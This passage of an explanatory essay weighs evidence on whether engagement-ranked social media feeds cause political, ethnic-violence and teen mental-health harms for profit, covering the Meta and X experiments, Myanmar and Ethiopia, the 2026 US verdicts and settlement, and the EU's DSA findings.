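Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his co-authors did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued that the study had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that limited misinformation more strictly than usual.

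In a separate Meta dataset that counts views of widely shared links, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until early March 2021. The original study had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

The emergency changes might explain a little under half of that gap. On a scale where the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is 100, the ranked feed's was 59. If the changes lowered the ranked figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, still below the chronological feed's. The true fraction is probably smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day. The estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes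 took effect.

Bagchi and colleagues therefore showed that the experiment can't establish how Facebook's ordinary algorithm treats misinformation. Their evidence is less relevant to the null results on attitudes. The ordinary algorithm could have larger political effects if it shows people much more misinformation than the emergency version did, but the later experiment that removed 70% of that content showed no sign of such effects.

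Guess and his co-authors had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Two of them, Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer, have since defended the project's independence. Their *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025) rejects the charge that the project let Meta control how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. That omission is hard to defend, since the researchers had registered their own plans in advance and readers could not have known that the company was altering the comparison. Later work from the same project does discuss the measures, and suggests they reduced the number of very large misinformation cascades.

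Meta's decision to end the measures matters more to the argument about profit than the dispute over the experiment does. Bagchi and colleagues cite reporting by Jeff Horwitz in which some employees said the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth. If they are right, Meta had a ranking that showed people less misinformation and gave it up for commercial reasons.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

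The Meta studies took ranking away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested adding it, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Without X's involvement, the team recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

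Of the 4,965 participants who finished the study, 1,206 (about a quarter) had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Some of them stayed on it and others switched to the ranked feed. The other participants had started with the ranked feed, and about half of them switched it off.

| Difference in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
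| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it on or off didn't change affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The ranked feed seems to have affected what people thought about particular issues in the news without making them like the other side any less.

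The team collected the first hundred posts from each feed for several hundred participants to see what the ranker had added. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feeds. Political activists' share of posts rose from 21.5% in the chronological feeds to 27.3% in the ranked ones, and news organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

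Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. Suppose a woman who follows no political accounts switches from a chronological feed to a ranked one. The ranked feed shows her a conservative activist's post about immigration, and she follows him. If an experiment then puts her back on the chronological feed, she still sees his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

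Their data support several steps of this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. At the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown them 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have shown people who had never switched. These measurements come from only some of the participants, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

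This could reconcile the X experiment with the chronological-feed study at Meta, where most people had presumably already followed the accounts they found through Facebook's ranker. It explains the other Meta studies less easily. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that people already followed, and found no effect. If followed accounts sustain people's opinions, showing people less from those accounts should have made some difference. Perhaps opinions last after the posts that formed them have gone, or perhaps X in 2023 was more persuasive than Facebook in 2020.

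People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one. In this sample they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on traits like these did not remove the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off, but reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a dislike of having a company choose what they read.

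### Whether a rightward tilt points to profit

A platform that sells advertising has no obvious reason to favour conservative opinions over liberal ones. The tilt could be a side effect of ranking for engagement, which increases revenue. Posts in the ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds, and people who switched to the ranked feed used X more. If conservative activists were drawing the most reactions in 2023, ranking by engagement would have promoted them regardless of their politics. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi takes this view in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), and expects the same kind of ranking to favour other political positions in other countries.

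Another possibility is that the owner wanted the feed to favor the right. Elon Musk had bought the company about nine months before the experiment and endorsed Trump a year after it, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on an owner's preferences. But Twitter's own study had already found more amplification for the main right-wing party in six of seven countries in 2020, before Musk bought the company. So his ownership can't be the whole explanation, though it might have increased an existing tilt.

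Comparing conservative and liberal posts for which X's model predicted the same reactions would help separate these explanations. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than predicted engagement would be raising them. Only X has the data to do this properly. For now, the experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can change opinions, and the increase in use is consistent with a commercial motive for ranking in general. The direction in which opinions changed is not further evidence that X was pursuing profit.

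The effect in the experiment also seemed to depend on the audience. The ranker raised the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and independents, the share rose much less, from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet most of the change in opinion occurred among them. The sample was too small to be sure of this difference, but the pattern suggests that the ranker strengthened views people were already inclined to hold.

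### Reranking hostile political posts

A ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so comparing the two may miss the effect of one kind of post. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their 1,256 participants were American X users, either Democrats or Republicans, who installed a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign.

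Each time a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which scored every political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones that agreed with the user's politics for another. Each group had its own comparison group, whose feeds were left unchanged. The changes began after three days of ordinary use and lasted a week.

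Participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4), but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change on X.

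The estimates are imprecise, with plausible values for the first effect ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-degree change with how much the American public's feelings change in about three years. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect but could mislead readers about its duration. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say whether the change lasted a month. A later six-month experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, which suggests that such effects can last while the altered ranking continues.

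These results are compatible with the null findings at Meta because the experiments changed exposure to hostile material by very different amounts. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, participants saw 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile political posts by 91% and moved a median of 22 such posts per person each day. They also excluded people whose feeds had hardly any politics. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), Quattrociocchi argues that changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing which side they hear from often does little.

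It is harder to say how much of people's hostility comes from X's own ranking, because the researchers removed nearly all hostile posts, including those that a chronological feed would have shown. In the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking raised the hostile share of political posts only from 37% to 44%. If the effect on feelings is proportional to the change in exposure, scaling down from the group that saw fewer hostile posts gives a contribution from the ranker of about 0.4 degrees. But the group that saw more had a similar-sized effect from an increase of only 23%, and scaling from that group gives about 2 degrees. The experiment and the audit defined hostility differently, so both estimates are rough. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual ranker and found no effect on affective polarisation in seven weeks, which favours the lower estimate.

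If hostile posts kept people on X, demoting those posts would cost the company money. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an early version of the paper, found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes.

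### Ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia

The most serious accusation against ranking is that it has contributed to killings. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, nationalist monks, politicians and soldiers had used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as vermin and invaders.

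In 2018, a UN-appointed fact-finding mission reported that Myanmar's top generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet, and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission did not claim to have measured how much violence the posts caused. It asked for an independent examination of that question and complained that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

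Much of what went wrong in Myanmar was a failure to find and remove posts that broke Facebook's rules. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people who could read Burmese were reviewing problem posts for Facebook. Soldiers spread propaganda through pages disguised as pop stars' fan pages. Such posts would have reached the pages' followers in a chronological feed too. In November 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, Facebook admitted that it had not been doing enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

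Amnesty International argued in 2022 that this admission left out the company's own part in spreading the posts. According to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), Facebook had for years presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that it had moderated badly. Amnesty said that Facebook's business depended on engagement, and that the algorithms it built actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because hatred draws reactions. Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable, and pointed to its safety work in Myanmar since then.

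Amnesty relied partly on the documents that Frances Haugen had copied. In one from 2019, a Facebook employee wrote of compelling evidence that the product's basic mechanics, including recommendations and optimising for engagement, helped hate speech to flourish. Another concerned a 2020 video of Ashin Wirathu, a monk notorious for preaching against Muslims. Facebook had banned Wirathu two years earlier, but moderators had failed to remove the video, and more than 70% of its views came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they watched something else.

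This is good evidence that Facebook's recommendations could spread such material in Myanmar. But the video appeared three years after the massacres, and the 2019 document is about the platform in general. Facebook's best-documented ranking change, the points system of January 2018, came too late to contribute to the violence of 2017, though Facebook was already ranking posts by engagement. Outsiders lack a record of who saw the anti-Rohingya posts of 2016 and 2017, and of how many of those people would have seen them in a feed without ranking.

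Even with that record, a researcher would have to show that the extra views contributed to the violence. Myanmar's army carried out most of the killing on its commanders' orders, and it had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. Propaganda may have mattered more for recruiting civilians to help, or for persuading the rest of the country to accept what the army did. These effects require different evidence, and nobody has studied them with experiments like the American ones.

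The closest causal evidence on social media and ethnic violence comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees increased on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. The link disappeared during local internet and Facebook outages, which suggests that Facebook use helped cause the attacks. But an outage cuts off the whole service, including groups, messages and posts from friends, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

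The null results from America don't rule out that Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Nyhan and colleagues attribute theirs partly to Americans' many other sources of information, an explanation that applies poorly to Myanmar. Surveys of average attitudes would also miss the few people in a town who decide to join a mob.

In late 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, gunmen killed a chemistry professor outside his home in the northern town of Bahir Dar. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that for weeks Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts that called for his father's murder and included the professor's photograph and home address. Meareg says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and it did nothing. He sued Meta in Kenya in 2022. By late August 2026, no court had heard the substance of the case, according to *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026).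 Meta has said that its rules forbid incitement to violence and that it employs staff with local knowledge to enforce them.

Meareg's complaint makes one accusation about moderation and another about ranking, which need different evidence. His reports to Facebook and its replies could show whether it ignored a warning. To show that ranking contributed to the killing, he would need Meta's records of how the posts spread, and some reason to think that the killers, or someone who directed them, saw the posts because the algorithm recommended them.

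Rohingya refugees have had difficulty getting a court to consider such evidence. Two women sued Meta in the United States, alleging that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. The main issue has been Section 230, the American law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. After the federal appeals court for the western states ruled, the women asked its full bench to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. A decision that the law protects Meta would end the suit without settling whether the algorithms contributed to the destruction.

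The pursuit of profit could have contributed to these deaths even if ranking had no effect. Moderators who read Burmese or Amharic cost money, and users in Myanmar and Ethiopia brought in very little advertising revenue. A company that entered those markets to gain users but put off hiring moderators would have saved money at those users' expense.

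## Whether ranked feeds harm young people: the evidence and the court cases

Courts have examined ranked feeds most closely in cases about teenagers. In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials, failed on appeal to stop thousands of similar lawsuits, and agreed to pay up to $17 billion to most American states. That year the European Commission also issued three preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

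Plaintiffs and regulators broadly agree in arguing that platforms earn more when people stay longer, so they rank posts and design their apps to increase use. They say some teenagers then use the apps compulsively, and some see video after video about dieting or suicide, and that this damages their health. In a summary of its lawsuit, the New Mexico Department of Justice also alleges that Meta's recommendation systems steered children's accounts towards predatory adults. Ranking plays a different part in each of these alleged harms, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

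### Designing for teenagers' time

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury in Oakland that if people step away from the product, the company is "not going to make any money" (Ortutay and Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Meta's internal goals for time spent make his claim easy to accept.

In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court quotes a Meta presentation from May 2020. One slide has an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and another from there to "Less Time Spent". In the same presentation, Meta's researchers wrote that the pull of novelty and reward leaves teenagers "very vulnerable" while the part of the brain responsible for judgement is still maturing. Witnesses also described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scrolling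 and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

Most of this concerns notifications and page design. On ranking, Meta's researchers wrote in a June 2023 presentation that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" and that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" than adults, which roughly means more encounters with harmful material. Engagement could play a larger part in ranking for teenagers even if Meta used the same weights for everyone. People who like and comment more have higher predicted probabilities of doing so, which makes engagement a larger share of the scores that rank their feeds.

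Arvind Narayanan, who wrote an essay on how these ranking systems work, testified as an expert in the case. He said Meta could give well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, and judge changes over longer periods than its usual short experiments cover.

### Compulsive use

In August 2022, Meta's own staff reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were on the app at hours that probably cut into their sleep. The youngest users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives. On Facebook, the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage users spent at least 290 minutes a day.

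Compulsive use may matter more than total screen time. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children and asked them questions such as whether they had tried to use social media less and failed. Those whose answers showed increasingly addictive use over the years were about twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour later. Total screen time at the start of the study didn't predict suicidal behaviour. But a child in distress may turn to a phone for relief and find it hard to stop, and an observational study can't fully separate that from harm done by the phone.

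### Harmful themes and harmful contacts

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, describes the second route, in which TikTok recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission considers this dangerous when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

Researchers have tried to reproduce the effect with test accounts on TikTok. For *Driven into Darkness*, Amnesty International (2023) set up accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts that had shown interest in mental health were potentially harmful videos on that subject, about ten times as many as other accounts received. For *Deadly by Design*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2022) ran eight accounts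 for half an hour each, pausing on and liking videos about body image and mental health. One account received suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes. TikTok responded that this activity didn't resemble how real people use the app.

TikTok's objection to the second test is reasonable, since real teenagers also watch videos about football and cats and skip some of the sad ones. The comparison between Amnesty's accounts is more useful because both kinds were artificial and differed only in interest. It shows that the ranker recommends more distressing material when an account signals an interest in it, but not how many teenagers get such feeds.

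An internal Meta study comes closer to that. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company had surveyed 1,149 teenagers on Instagram and then looked at their feeds. "Eating disorder adjacent" content, such as prominent displays of body parts and judgements about them, made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. Meta's researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell which came first. A girl who dislikes her body may linger on such pictures, and the ranker will then show her more. If so, the ranker didn't create her worry, but it still showed vulnerable teenagers about three times as much of this content as the others.

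The clearest harm from recommendation in the New Mexico record involves suggested accounts rather than posts. Meta found in tests in June 2019 that Instagram recommended more minors' accounts to users who already followed some, and that 26% of the people it suggested to "groomers", adults seeking to exploit children, were teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Béjar testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, including when the interest is "little girls". Ordinary engagement prediction was working as intended, but for adults seeking to exploit children. A chronological feed of posts from accounts they already followed would not have suggested new accounts to them.

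### How large the average effect is

The most disputed claim is that heavy use makes teenagers ill. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 on an internal survey in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that for eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Neither figure is strong evidence of cause, because people are poor judges of how they would have felt without an app.

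In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. In a consensus report that Meta put before the New Mexico court, the US National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

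Studies that follow children over time have produced different results on whether social media use leads to depression. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Jason Nagata and colleagues, 2025) tracked 11,876 American children from age nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, symptoms of depression tended to be slightly higher a year later, with coefficients below 0.1, but a rise in symptoms didn't predict more use. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues followed about 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester for three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year, in girls or boys.

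Experiments are better at showing cause and effect but rarely include children. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid adults to leave one of the apps for six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who left for one week, Facebook users improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression, and Instagram users by 0.041. The Instagram result came mainly from women under 25, a comparison the team had not planned. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten experiments on abstaining from social media, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

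The state's evidence in court sounded far more alarming. Zachary Ward, an expert in health statistics, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils, adjusting for other influences it recorded. He estimated that 26% of the young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media, and that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern because of social media. He also attributed 21% of such concerns to social media. Together, the last two figures imply that nearly half of the children had some concern, so "concern" must cover much more than diagnosed illness.

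Epidemiologists usually calculate such a share from two numbers:

share of cases due to exposure = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is the factor by which exposure multiplies their risk of the condition. In the New Mexico survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than the rest to have symptoms of depression. Suppose half of all students used it that much. If social media caused the whole difference, R would be 1.36 and the share 15%. If two-thirds of the difference arose because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, R would be 1.12 and the share 6%. Data collected at one moment can't show how much of the difference social media caused, and researchers can adjust only for the other influences the survey measured.

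Even so, a small effect on each teenager can account for a large share of depression cases. Suppose that without social media 10% of teenagers would be depressed, and that social media makes every teenager 0.1 SD worse off. The proportion who are depressed rises to about 12%, and roughly one case in six is then due to social media. Ward's 26% would require an effect nearly twice as big, which is more than the deactivation experiments found in adults. A small average can also hide large effects on a minority. If 4% of users were one SD worse off and nobody else changed, the average effect would be 0.04 SD, about what Allcott and colleagues measured for Instagram.

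Meta's expert witnesses argued that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid called their approach "restrictive" and preferred to weigh the research together with testimony from clinicians, schools and Meta's own staff. The legal test he applied requires only that a cause be a significant link to the harm, and it allows for other causes. His ruling is compatible with the National Academies' conclusion, but his finding that Meta is a "substantial contributing factor" in a statewide crisis goes further than the experiments do.

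### Separating the ranker from the app

Almost all of this research compares using social media more with using it less. Someone who leaves Instagram loses messages, friends' holiday photographs and like counts as well as the ranking algorithm, so the results give at most a rough limit on the effect of ranking.

Facebook's early history suggests that an unranked network can do harm. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so the harm probably came from things such as students comparing themselves with others, which a chronological feed would not remove.

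In the 2020 experiments, adults with a chronological feed spent 10% less time on Instagram. If harm were proportional to time, ranking would account for about a tenth of Instagram's effect on mood, or around 0.004 SD on Allcott and colleagues' estimate, which is far too small for any survey to detect. But this calculation leaves out what people see during the other 90% of their time, which is what worries the Commission and Amnesty. We can also infer little from it about TikTok, whose main page would hardly exist without a ranker.

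A better test would assign teenagers at random to ranked or unranked feeds and follow their sleep and mood for a year. Platforms could run this test, but they have reason to fear the result. According to a court filing unsealed in November 2025, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found in 2020 that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and its spokesman said the method was flawed. That is possible, since participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better.

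### The verdicts of March 2026

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their design had made her depressed and anxious about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta, whose share was $4.2 million. Meta replied that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health. Google said YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network.

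The sums are trivial for both companies, but thousands of other plaintiffs have made similar claims. The verdict is limited evidence about ranking because the jurors had to decide whether the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in one woman's injuries, but not how much autoplay, notifications or recommendations had each contributed.

In Santa Fe, the first of two New Mexico trials had ended on 24 March with a $375 million penalty against Meta. Jurors counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum fine of $5,000 for each. They had to estimate how many people under 18 used Meta's platforms as a result of the company's failure to properly inform them of the risks. The penalty therefore punished Meta for misleading people, not for injuring them with a feed.

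Judge Biedscheid heard the injury question in May, without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, a total he had reduced because other companies share the blame. Source NM reports that $420 million of it is for treatment.

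The order does not require Meta to change its feed. Biedscheid accepted that recommendations can "rabbit hole" users and that autoplay and infinite scroll help make the apps "irresistibly compelling". Yet he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He found the state's requests too vague to enforce and said that running Meta's ranking would be like putting the factory in receivership. He also reasoned that changes to the feed would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the liability shield for websites, and that restricting Meta alone would send teenagers to its rivals. The last point resembles Tristan Harris's argument about a race to the bottom.

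He did change one kind of recommendation by barring Meta from suggesting a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the child. This restriction matches the evidence well, since he had concluded that recommended contacts between adults and adolescents caused the most serious exploitation.

Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, quote the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed that the judge had left alone the features she considers most important. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's digital lives at the London School of Economics, told them that the evidence for any single feature will be weaker than the evidence for the features combined. This poses a problem for a court that wants to order only changes it can justify individually. Meta said it would appeal.

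### Section 230 and the free-speech objection

On 10 August the federal appeals court for the western states rejected an attempt by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to stop thousands of addiction lawsuits. The companies had argued that Section 230 made them immune, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The court did not decide whether anybody had been harmed.

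Claims about ranking face more legal obstacles than the other claims. In November 2023 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, allowed many design claims, such as those about weak parental controls. But she held that Section 230 barred others, including the claim that the companies had defectively designed their algorithms to promote addictive engagement. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned people. This helps explain why so much of the litigation concerns what Meta disclosed.

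Besides the statute, the companies raise a constitutional objection. They argue that choosing which posts to show and in what order is an editorial decision, so a court that punishes the design of a feed punishes those decisions. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) against a California law restricting teenagers' feeds, Meta says its employees curate other people's posts by writing content policies and designing algorithms. Newspaper editors also pick stories that will hold readers, and novelists can't be sued for writing books that keep children up all night.

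The Supreme Court gave this argument considerable support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where it treated a platform's curation under its own content standards as expression. But the majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Meta's ranking systems use both content standards and user behavior. Its staff decide to demote clickbait, while a model predicts from a girl's pauses that she will look at thin bodies. It is hard to say what Meta is expressing when it ranks posts by that prediction, especially since the company usually maintains that her own choices shape her feed.

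The usual reply is that plaintiffs object to the platform's design, not to any message. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it built its case on Meta's conduct, "not content moderation". One test of such a claim is whether the harm would remain if every video in the feed were harmless. A boy who can't stop watching cartoons at two in the morning would still lose sleep, so a rule about night-time notifications or autoplay needn't refer to content. But a girl who sees a hundred videos about fasting is harmed by what is in them. The reply therefore works well for compulsive use but badly for rabbit holes, where ranking matters most.

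Judges disagree even about simpler features such as like counts. Biedscheid thought like counts had little to do with content and ordered Meta to hide them from minors by default. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states had blocked the part of California's law that would have done the same, because it singled out one kind of information.

### What Meta agreed to change

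The trial of the states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted just over a week before Meta settled for up to $17 billion. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that about $12 billion is guaranteed and that Meta will owe the rest only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. Spread over ten years, the full amount comes to $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement, and Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

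The terms resemble the New Mexico order, with stricter limits on time.

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it |
| Night | No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Same, and no access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it |
| School hours | No notifications | No notifications by default |
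| Like counts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
| Autoplay | Unchanged | User or parent can switch it off |
| Infinite scroll | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Ranking of posts | Unchanged | Optional non-personalised feed |

The settlement terms come mostly from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, describes the optional feed as chronological and notes that parents can make it the default. Meta says it will remind teenagers of the option from time to time. These terms do not change the weights or prediction targets of the existing ranker, which everyone else will keep using, as will any teenager who does nothing. Meetali Jain, head of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, complained to Bansal and Hendrix that the deal relies on parents when it should have dealt with default algorithms.

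The time limit may still affect ranking indirectly, because once a teenager has used up two hours, a more gripping video earns Meta nothing extra that day. But the limit will rarely matter to a typical user, since Meta's own milestone for Instagram in 2026 was 46 minutes a day. Until users reach the limit, Meta has as much reason as before to show them videos that keep them watching.

Meta must offer the new feed within four months of the settlement taking effect, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the court entered the judgment on 26 August, which puts the deadline in late December. The feed could provide the missing evidence about ranking if Meta sent its reminders to a random half of users, because researchers could then compare the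 two halves and estimate what switching does. Simply comparing teenagers who choose the feed with those who don't would mislead, because the two groups will differ in other ways. The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### The European findings

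The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. The European Commission can find a breach if a company failed to examine a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, without having to prove that a feed made a particular child ill. It can also treat the recommender itself as the source of the risk.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had ignored warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night, and its officials judged TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the description "categorically false". The Commission issued a preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram in July and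 one about TikTok's rabbit holes in November.

A company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission finalizes a preliminary finding. A final finding can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Meta's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly the same as the guaranteed part of the American settlement. The Commission can also require changes that the New Mexico judge thought he had no power to order. In February it suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

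## Whether less harmful ranking costs platforms money

How much money TikTok would lose by adapting its recommender, as the Commission suggested, depends on whether people would use a milder feed as much as the current one. Whether milder ranking loses money is also the best test of the profit critique. If a company could rank less harmfully without losing money, profit couldn't explain why it doesn't, and critics would have to blame neglect, politics or ignorance of what works. Profit is a sufficient explanation if milder ranking is expensive, though the company may have other reasons too.

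Facebook's records include one improvement that seems to have cost the company nothing, since users stayed just as active after it stopped counting the angry reaction. But that reaction was only one term in a long ranking formula. Since 2022, researchers have changed much larger parts of people's feeds and recorded the effect on their use.

### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

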